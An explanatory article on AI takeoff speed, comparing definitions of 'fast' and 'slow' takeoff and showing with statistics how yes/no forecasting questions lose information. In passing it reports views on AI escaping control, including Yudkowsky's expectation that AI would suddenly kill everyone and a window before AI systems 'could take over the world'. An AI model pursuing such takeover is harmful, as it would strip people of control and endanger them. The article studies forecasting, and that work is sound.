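# Yes/no questions in AI forecasting and the debate over AI takeoff

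## What is AI takeoff, and how are forecasting questions built?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, or to the upheaval in science and the economy that such AI would cause. People mainly disagree about how long the transition would last. Some expect weeks or months, others expect years or decades, and some expect no transition that would count as a takeoff.

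The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people do such work at the frontier today. Once AI can replace them, developers could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more, and these would build successors that do the work even better. The loop could slow because each new discovery may take more effort than the last and some tasks are hard to automate. In GovAI's view, preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome these obstacles and fit years of progress into months. Naam (2026) is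 sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

Writers define the start and end of AI takeoff differently. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the classic definition as the period from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work) to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms vague and prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year. Tom Davidson's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses an earlier starting point, when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends takeoff when it can readily automate 100%. Writers also disagree about what "fast" and "slow" describe.

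The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how long governments, companies and researchers have to react. Cotra reasons that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on all the others. A slow takeoff leaves more time for safety work, so the Global Priorities Project concluded that people with any influence should push for one. It also concluded that researchers should aim their present work at fast takeoffs, where less safety work would get done in total and each extra piece would matter more. To plan for uncertainty about the speed, the RAND Corporation advises the US government to spend money now on keeping options open, according to the summary by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*.

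### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff concerns how fast things change afterwards. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made both kinds of forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel's timeline was that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years at most, and possibly in months. On takeoff, Patel argued that automated research would compress so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. A reader could accept the timeline and still reject the takeoff claim. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world.

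The date of AGI and the speed of takeoff may still be correlated, but the direction is unclear. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay reconstructing a position held by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sets out the argument that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. Cotra instead expects takeoff to be slower if it starts later. Either way, a forecast that gives only a date for AGI doesn't specify the speed of takeoff.

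### Four kinds of question

Forecasters answer a forecasting question by giving probabilities about something that people can later check. The common formats differ in what the forecaster must provide. In late October 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, had AI questions in all of these formats.

A yes/no question, or binary question, has two possible outcomes, and the forecaster answers with one probability. One such question, which resolved No, was whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI.

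The answer to a numeric question is a quantity. The forecaster gives a distribution showing how likely different values are, rather than only a best guess. One Metaculus question was about the highest score any system would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The combined forecast had a median of 96.5 and put half its probability between 94.4 and 98.3.

In a date question, forecasters estimate when a defined event will happen. For the first "weakly general" AI system, the median was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The early end of that range was already in the past, so either forecasters thought a qualifying system might exist unrecognised, or some of them had not updated their forecasts.

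A conditional question asks about one outcome assuming that another has occurred. One example is the Metaculus question closest to the takeoff debate, which asks how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast was 28.1 months, with an interquartile range of 8.45 to 117 months. Conditional questions can also have yes/no answers. On one such question, forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI.

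A conditional pair on Metaculus links a "parent" question to a "child" question. Forecasters estimate the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. When the parent resolves, Metaculus cancels the branch for the outcome that did not occur and does not score it. The parent must be a yes/no question, but the child's answer can now be a number or a date, according to *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*.

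A question about when an event will happen also contains a yes/no question, because the event may never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks the two parts separately. Experts first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. They then gave the year, assuming that it happens, and the median was 2050. Together, these answers put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (The product is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one part may not have the median answer to the other.) Quoting 2050 alone would suggest a 50% chance by that year, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100.

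The definition of the event also contains thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that managed 89% of the tasks would not count. The answer is a date on a continuous scale, but the panelists still have to decide, yes or no, whether AGI has arrived.

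### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine the answer to a question once the outcome is known. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and says that two careful readers should agree on what they are predicting. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to define their terms, name an authoritative data source, say what happens if that source disappears, and consider edge cases.

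The guidelines include a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively whether the event happened? "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly on this test because nobody has said how to recognise such a goal. "Will takeoff be fast?" does no better. Metaculus recommends breaking a vague question into several specific ones. Instead of asking about American decline, for instance, an author might ask about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the ratio of public debt to GDP. Each of these is an operationalization, a measurable stand-in for a vague concept, and each can fail to match that concept.

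Sometimes the criteria fail anyway. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but don't fit the question. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, whoever creates a market also resolves it and may use personal judgment, so users can bet on things that no strict rule could settle. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases.

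One market on Manifold turns takeoff into a yes/no question: will six months or fewer pass between the site's declaring AGI and its declaring superintelligence? Monthly polls of users, which don't define "artificial general intelligence", decide both dates. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. Bettors therefore have to forecast two shifts in users' opinion. This means they can't directly apply the probability from the Metaculus forecast, whose lower quartile of 8.45 months implies less than a 25% chance of six months or fewer.

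### How platforms and panels combine forecasts

Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. If three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is 60%. If the person who said 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%. One reason to use a median is that a single extreme forecast moves it little.

Prediction markets combine opinions through trade. A share in "Yes" pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price works as a probability. If the price is 0.50 and a trader believes the chance is 60%, they expect a profit of 0.10 per share, and their buying pushes the price up. Manifold uses a currency that can't be exchanged for cash, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. The price depends on how much each trader is willing to stake, so one confident trader with a large balance can affect it more than ten doubtful ones.

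Expert panels collect forecasts by survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. The organisers usually report each group's median. They also collect written reasons, which a market price doesn't show. Some panels are very small. In a pilot, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about AI speeding up its own development. In groups this small, one or two people changing their minds can shift the median.

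### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. On questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction on Metaculus averaged 0.108. A related measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is used for numeric forecasts.

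The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting it honestly gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.25.

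Not every plausible rule behaves this way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with higher scores being better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and scores 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% scores 0.80. This rule rewards people for overstating their confidence. Metaculus itself uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

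Proper scoring rules are limited as an incentive for honest forecasts. A single outcome can't show whether 70% was a good forecast, so scores are informative only over many resolved questions, and questions about takeoff resolve slowly if at all. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200. Forecasters may answer it honestly, but probably not because they fear a bad score.

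### Three claims about yes/no questions

Critics of yes/no questions on takeoff tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that such questions lose information, because one probability about one threshold reveals less than a whole distribution. This is mathematically true, and only the amount lost is unsettled. A stronger claim is that yes/no questions mislead the debate, for example by turning two people into opponents when their estimates differ slightly but fall on either side of a cut-off. Establishing this requires evidence about how people write, answer and read the questions. The strongest claim is that better questions would eliminate the disagreement.

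None of these guarantees the next. Losing information may do no harm if a decision depends on exactly the threshold in the question. Two forecasters who share every definition and state their full distributions may still differ by a factor of ten on how long takeoff will last.

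## What have "fast" and "slow" takeoff meant?

Since 2008, writers on AI have used "fast" and "slow" takeoff to describe at least four variables: how long the transition lasts, how closely progress follows its earlier trend, how soon AI arrives, and whether a single project gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Successive authors redefined the words, and people still use most of the resulting meanings.

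### One project or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson held the first long debate about takeoff on a blog in 2008. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking would improve in a new way, and compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = mt, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, they grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt).

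Yudkowsky thought that an AI feeding its improvements back into itself would either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM", rapidly becoming far more capable than humans. He put the timescale at hours or weeks, not years or decades. A gradual takeoff that people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

If the keyhole is narrow, sorting takeoffs into fast and slow loses little, because hardly any probability lies in between. One commenter objected that m can take any value. With m = 0.7 per year, ability doubles about once a year, and with m = 0.7 per day it doubles about once a day. The equation has no border between fast and slow. Yudkowsky answered a similar challenge by saying that the human timescale covers only a small part of the possible range, so an AI would probably be much slower or much faster.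 This argument rests on intuition about the range, and Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could calculate the trajectory.

Hanson mainly disputed Yudkowsky's view that the jump would be local. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a survey of how people use the term, says Hanson expected no project, or small set of projects, to outstrip the rest of the world. AI would be an input to the economy, like electricity. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, with each invention helping people make the next. But Barnett points out that Hanson also argued machine intelligence could make the economy double in months, compared with about 23 years at 3% annual growth. The "slow" side of this debate was therefore predicting extremely fast economic growth.

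### Bostrom's durations

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a system takes to get from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, which leaves a takeoff of three weeks with no obvious category. Bostrom chose the categories based on how much people could do during the takeoff. Governments could react over decades, and developers could test each system before building a more powerful one, but nobody could do much in a few days, and the outcome would depend heavily on which project reached superintelligence first. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not exclude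 a slow one.

Other writers also defined takeoff speed by duration but set different boundaries. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a wiki page on the forum where much of this debate takes place, defines a hard takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. The older LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades, so a five-year takeoff is soft by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's. In Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, a fast takeoff might take computers from below human level to far above it in days or weeks, a period that starts earlier than Bostrom's.

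### Christiano's growth rates

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, redefined the terms by the pattern of economic growth rather than the abilities of AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast.

Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" world grows several times faster than the present one. Many people missed this. One LessWrong commenter remembered acquaintances who dismissed Yudkowsky's view as science fiction and preferred Christiano's slow takeoff because it sounded sensible, although Christiano had compared it to the industrial revolution at 100 times the speed. If the industrial revolution lasted 150 years, that is 18 months, though another commenter thought Christiano had 5 to 10 years in mind. In *Davidson On Takeoff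 Speeds* (2023), Alexander made the same point by comparing slow takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

Some people expect AI to raise growth only slightly. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, the doubling time falls from 35 years to 28. Read literally, Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, because output never doubles in four years. Barnett avoids this absurd result with a separate category, "no takeoff", for the view that growth never becomes very high.

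### Continuous and discontinuous progress

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, defined a technological discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. Computer chess, for example, had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. Barnett defined the opposite, a continuous takeoff, as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from extrapolating past progress.

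A continuous takeoff can still be very short. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, although it could look like one to people living through it. Whether progress seems discontinuous also depends on which trend people extrapolate. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the past 10,000 years, which fits a single accelerating curve, the kind of trend the essay calls "continuous, but fast". Someone can call that curve continuous and still see the industrial revolution as a sudden jump when looking at the scale of millennia.

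### Time or useful work

Bostrom cared about duration because it limits what people can do before superintelligence arrives. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) proposes measuring this directly, by how much useful work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. Calendar time is a poor guide if AI makes researchers more productive. If new tools make every computer scientist 100 times as effective, one month of work equals more than eight years at the old rate. In an extreme case, where the first human-level AIs are simulated people who share humanity's values, a transition of a few days could still be fully under control.

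The proposal offers only rough measures of this work, such as the number of AI safety papers published in the interval. A commenter objected that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and that people's effectiveness can change greatly in a crisis, as industrial output did in the Second World War. The measure therefore can't show whether a takeoff leaves enough time. It could still be used to rank two scenarios if someone found a better unit than papers.

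Barnett's survey also includes Tobias Baumann's proposal to define a soft takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises. This definition doesn't require saying when AI reaches "human level", which Baumann thought unlikely to happen in all domains at once.

| Author | Start | End | Unit | What the terms mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI that can improve its own design | AI far beyond everything else | Hours or weeks | Hard: one AI outgrows the world's ability to control it |
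| Hanson | None | None | Gap between projects | "Slow": many projects advance together, perhaps very quickly |
| Bostrom | Roughly human-level AI | Strong superintelligence | Clock time | Fast: minutes to days; moderate: months to years; slow: decades to centuries |
| Christiano | First four-year doubling of world output | First one-year doubling | Doubling times | Slow: the four-year doubling finishes first; fast: it does not |
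| AI Impacts and Barnett | None | None | Years of past progress | Continuous: on trend; discontinuous: well above it |
| *Redefining Fast Takeoff* | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Useful alignment work | Fast: people get little done; slow: they get a lot done |
| Baumann | None | None | AI's share of economic activity | Soft: the share rises gradually |
| Davidson | AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can readily automate 100% | Calendar time | A length in years, with no cut-off |

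### One scenario, several labels

These definitions can give opposite answers about the same future. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world where AI develops gradually but hardly affects total output until it is close to transforming the economy. As an invented example, suppose AI takes four years to go from human level to strong superintelligence. World output starts at 100, of which AI produces 0.02. AI's part then grows tenfold each year, while the rest grows at its usual 3%.

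| Year | Output from AI | Other output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 103.0 | 103.2 | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | 106.1 | 108.1 | 5% |
| 3 | 20 | 109.3 | 129.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 200 | 112.6 | 312.6 | 142% |

The transition lasts four years, so it is moderate by Bostrom's definition and soft by the older LessWrong Wiki definition. It is fast by Christiano's definition, because output more than doubles in the final year after growing by only about a third in the previous four. Progress is continuous if we measure AI's own output, which stays on its trend throughout, but if we measure total output, the last year contains as much growth as about 30 ordinary years.

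Regulation and bureaucracy can hold back a technology that already works, so Yudkowsky expects something like year 2, when AI is beyond human level but produces only 2% of world output. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed Christiano's picture of growth accelerating as AI approaches its full power. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

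The labels can also swap. Suppose that AI below human level doubles world output between 2030 and 2034, that output had never doubled within a year before 2034, and that the first human-level AI, in 2035, becomes strongly superintelligent in two days. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's.

### When "slow" means sooner

No one in the first table defined a slow takeoff as one that comes late, but many people took it that way. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant a longer wait, complained about the confusion in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). Christiano, who in Raemon's view popularised the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a late one, which made the two easy to confuse.

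Raemon thought that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, bring superintelligence earlier than a sharp one, because developers would use each generation of AI to help build the next. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI development until near the end. For example, useful AI assistants might start speeding up research in 2027 and lead to superintelligence in 2032. Without them, human researchers might work at the old pace until 2035 and then build a system that becomes superintelligent within a month. The "slow" takeoff would last five years instead of one month, but finish three years sooner. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

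Christiano had made a similar claim in 2018, writing that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. The impact comes sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, but that date isn't fixed, and people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large impacts later, counting from today. A slow takeoff can come sooner through Raemon's mechanism, but whether it usually does depends on the forecaster's other beliefs.

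A commenter on Raemon's post defended the ordinary meaning of "fast". If driving gets someone to a party at 2 p.m. and the train gets them there at 5 p.m., the train can still be faster because the trip itself is shorter, which makes it the right choice for someone carrying an ice cream cake. But the commenter conceded that in a conversation about how soon AI will arrive, people will hear "fast" as "soon".

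### Better words, or numbers

Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and ran a poll in the comments. Raemon would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but expected people to find them too long. Other suggestions included "long" and "short", "predictable" and "unpredictable", and "hare" and "tortoise".

The discussion showed why no pair of terms could replace all the old uses. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI that is far better than people at everything, and pointed out that a smooth takeoff could make this very short. If transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, ordinary growth in computing might cover the gap in a year. Such a takeoff would be smooth and short but could still come late, because both numbers are enormous. Another commenter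 found smoothness too abstract and preferred to ask whether takeoff would be concentrated in one company or country, a question that goes back to Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky. A third proposed "economic" and "atomic", because both Yudkowsky and Christiano expect AI to remake the physical world suddenly at some point but disagree about whether rapid economic growth will come first. Raemon resisted terms that build in a theory of how takeoff works.

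One commenter raised a more basic objection, that any pair of words carries only one bit of information, which is far too little to describe a takeoff. "Slow" can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them, and chose the interval from when senior government officials recognize that AGI is approaching until AI systems could take over the world if they tried. Both ends are vague, but the length of the interval matters for planning because governments might take unprecedented action during it. Others suggested adding a unit, as in "months-long takeoff".

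Another commenter saw less of a problem, because people can treat "fast" and "slow" as a scale, like "hot" and "cold", and say that one takeoff is faster than another without dividing all takeoffs into two groups. This is a fair defence of using the words in conversation, and it answers the objection that they convey only one bit of information. But the comparison works only if both people are measuring the same interval.

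Two forecasts from the same thread show how the choice of starting point can change which takeoff counts as faster. One participant described takeoff with three numbers: the years until transformative AI, the further years until fully human-level AGI, and the further years until superintelligence. As of mid-2024, their own numbers were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and a friend's were 4, 2 and 0.1. Counting from transformative AI, the friend's takeoff was slower, at 2.1 years compared with the participant's 1.5. Counting from human-level AGI, the friend's was faster, at about five weeks compared with six months. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, now treats the speed and continuity of takeoff as separate factors and distinguishes both from timelines, but readers still need to know the starting point to interpret a forecast of speed.

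### How a weaker definition of AGI lengthens takeoff

People often measure takeoff from the arrival of AGI, but the definition of AGI has drifted. Cotra argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version. This exaggerates how long they expect takeoff to last, because they start counting from an earlier point.

Suppose two forecasters agree about everything that will happen. They both expect AI to do most office tasks with some supervision in 2027, match the best experts at all intellectual work in 2031, and become superintelligent in 2032. One calls the 2027 system AGI and reports short timelines and a five-year takeoff. The other reserves the term for the 2031 system and reports longer timelines and a one-year takeoff. They seem to disagree about both timelines and takeoff speed, and they would give opposite answers to a yes/no question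 about whether takeoff will last more than two years.

Published forecasts have the same problem. In Davidson's model, as Alexander reports it, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to 100% in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within a year. Reaching superhuman AI therefore takes up to about four years if counted from the 20% mark, but at most one if counted from the point where AI can do every job. The Metaculus median of 28.1 months starts from a "weak" AGI, so it can't be compared directly with Bostrom's categories, which start from a system at roughly human level.

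## How much information does a yes/no question lose?

Even if everyone agrees on when takeoff starts and ends, asking whether it will last less than 24 months loses information at two points. A forecaster who has a probability distribution over possible lengths reports only one probability, and whoever resolves the question later records Yes or No instead of the actual length. Either loss can happen without the other. A platform could ask the yes/no question and still record that takeoff lasted 31 months, or it could collect full distributions and check only the probability of a takeoff shorter than 24 months.

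### The same answer from different beliefs

A convenient way to describe beliefs about a duration is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. It has two parameters, the median m and the log standard deviation s, which measures uncertainty as a ratio. With s = 0.5, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 1.6 of the median. With s = 2, the factor is 7.4. The probability that takeoff lasts less than t months is

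P(T < t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 24 months, but one is confident (s = 0.5) and the other is uncertain (s = 2). At t = 24 the numerator is zero, so both answer 50% regardless of s.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Confident forecaster | Uncertain forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.002% | 15% |
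| 6 months | 0.3% | 24% |
| 12 months | 8% | 36% |
| 24 months | 50% | 50% |
| 48 months | 92% | 64% |
| 96 months | 99.7% | 76% |
| 192 months | 99.998% | 85% |

The two forecasters give identical answers to the 24-month question, but the confident one gives a takeoff of under three months a chance of about 1 in 60,000, and the uncertain one gives it about 1 in 7. That difference matters to anyone preparing for an emergency. The uncertain forecaster is not an extreme case, since the Metaculus forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence has quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months, which correspond to a log standard deviation of about 2.

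A yes/no question can also make a disagreement look deep. Suppose two other forecasters have medians of 20 and 30 months, both with s = 0.2. They would answer the 24-month question with 82% and 13%, but both would answer less than 1% to a 12-month question and at least 99% to a 48-month question. Added up over every possible threshold, the gap between their probabilities is about ten months, which is the difference between their average forecasts.

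The disagreement at 24 months is real, because both forecasters are confident and their distributions overlap by only about a third. But nobody could work out from the two answers how far apart the forecasters are, because one probability isn't enough to determine both the median and s of a lognormal distribution. Someone with a median of one month and s = 3.5 would also answer 82%, and one with a median of 20 years and s = 2.1 would also answer 13%.

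The apparent size of a disagreement therefore depends on who picks the threshold and why. Medical researchers have the same problem when they divide patients into "high" and "low" groups. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei warn in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006) that choosing the cut-off from the data leads to serious bias. Researchers who try every cut-off and keep the one that gives the strongest result get false positives 25–50% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. In data from a trial of patients with liver disease, the "optimal" cut-off for age made older patients appear to die at 4.2 times the rate of younger ones. When the three researchers chose cut-offs on one half of the data and applied them to the other, the median estimate over 50 repetitions was 1.8 times. An organiser who chose 24 months because it best separated two well-known forecasters would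 similarly exaggerate their disagreement.

### What a yes/no outcome leaves out

A takeoff of 23 months would resolve the question Yes, while takeoffs of 25 months and 20 years would both resolve it No. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) made the same point about psychological tests in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. Splitting people at the median puts some with nearly equal scores in opposite groups and treats others with very different scores as equal.

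How much information a yes/no question loses depends on what people want to learn from the outcome. The standard calculation assumes that they want to estimate the mean μ of a bell curve and already know its standard deviation σ. For lognormal durations, the bell curve describes the logarithm of the duration, and μ is the logarithm of the median duration.

Statisticians measure what an observation contributes by its Fisher information, which is larger when the observation better distinguishes between nearby values of μ. An exact observation has information 1/σ². Now suppose that the observer learns only whether the value exceeded a threshold c. Let z = (c − μ)/σ, and let p = 1 − Φ(z) be the probability of exceeding the threshold. If μ rises slightly, p rises at the rate φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The information in a yes/no observation is the square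 of this rate divided by the variance of the observation, p(1 − p):

φ(z)² / (σ² p(1 − p)).

Dividing by 1/σ² gives the share of the information that survives the cut:

share kept = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)).

When the threshold is at the median, z = 0, so φ(z)² = 1/(2π) and p(1 − p) = 1/4. The share is then 2/π, or about 64%, and it falls as the threshold moves away from the median.

| Position of the threshold | Information kept | Yes/no observations needed to match one exact observation |
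|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 1.6 |
| 10% tail | 34% | 2.9 |
| 1% tail | 7% | 14 |

Published estimates for a median split are close to this. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, estimated that the split reduces the variance one variable explains in another to 0.647 of its original value, and compared the loss of statistical power to discarding 38% of the cases. MacCallum and colleagues calculated a factor of 0.637, which matches 2/π, and a loss equivalent to reducing a sample of 50 people to 32. They split the variable used to make a prediction, not the outcome, but the formula is the same.

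The amount of information lost also depends on the shape of the distribution. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei report that splitting a predictor at its median keeps 65% of the efficiency if the predictor is normally distributed, but only 48% if it is exponentially distributed, with a long tail on one side.

The assumption that the spread is known is doubtful for takeoff. If it isn't known, a single threshold cannot distinguish a shift in the distribution from a change in its width. A commenter on a statistics blog gave an example with two groups that both have a mean of zero, but standard deviations of 1 and 2. About 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below −0.5, so someone who saw only those percentages might conclude that the second group had a lower average. A threshold can also hide a difference in spread. The confident and uncertain forecasters above both gave 50%, so neither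 Yes nor No could count in favour of either of them. The question therefore loses all the information about which one is right, rather than 36% of it.

Takeoff will also happen at most once, so there will be no sample to average. The formula still describes how much evidence a single outcome would provide, on average, for choosing between two models whose medians differ slightly. Learning only whether takeoff was longer or shorter than the median would provide about 64% as much evidence as learning its length. If the threshold were in the 1% tail, a Yes would be very informative but very unlikely, and a No would reveal little.

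### The cost in practice

Clinical trials show that the loss has practical consequences. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, summarised a study of 21,435 randomized trials written with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. About two thirds of the trials had a yes/no outcome. These had larger samples on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The study concluded that researchers recruit more patients to make up for the lost information, but not enough. The study compared different trials, and some outcomes, such as death, have only two values to begin with, so it does not isolate the effect of turning a numerical outcome into a yes/no one. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, reported a direct comparison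 on a single set of patients. A model that used the exact level of bilirubin in the blood explained 31% more of the variability than one that split patients at the median.

Splitting both variables into two categories loses more information than splitting one. In an example by MacCallum and colleagues, a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.32 if researchers split one variable at its median and to 0.26 if they split both. With 50 people, the chance of detecting the relationship drops from 84% to 63% and then to 45%. Readers of the takeoff debate do something similar when they sort forecasters into a "fast" camp and a "slow" camp and then ask which camp a yes/no outcome supports.

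In small samples, splitting a variable into two categories can strengthen a correlation purely by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 observations from a population with a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its median raised the correlation in 2,430 of them. The number of resolved questions about takeoff will be small for a long time, so if forecasters' views match events better after someone reduces them to "fast" and "slow", that will be weak evidence that the labels capture something real.

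### Scoring every threshold at once

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids the choice of a threshold by using all of them. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, define it as

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to a value of z or less, y is the value that occurred, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is therefore the Brier score for the yes/no question "Will the value be z or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over every z.

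Suppose a forecaster thinks that takeoff will last either 12 months or 36 months, with equal probability, and it lasts 24. For every threshold between 12 and 36 months, the forecaster's probability is 0.5 and the Brier score is 0.25. For every other threshold, the score is zero. The CRPS is therefore 0.25 × 24 = 6 months. A forecaster who was certain of 36 months would have scored 12 months, the size of the error. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) notes that the CRPS is the same as the Brier score if the only possible values are 0 and 1.

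The sum of the Brier scores for the seven thresholds in the first table is a rough version of the CRPS, and it differs between the two forecasters who both answered 50%.

| Actual length of takeoff | Forecaster | Brier score at 24 months | Sum of seven Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | Confident | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 30 months | Uncertain | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 5 months | Confident | 0.25 | 2.09 |
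| 5 months | Uncertain | 0.25 | 1.46 |

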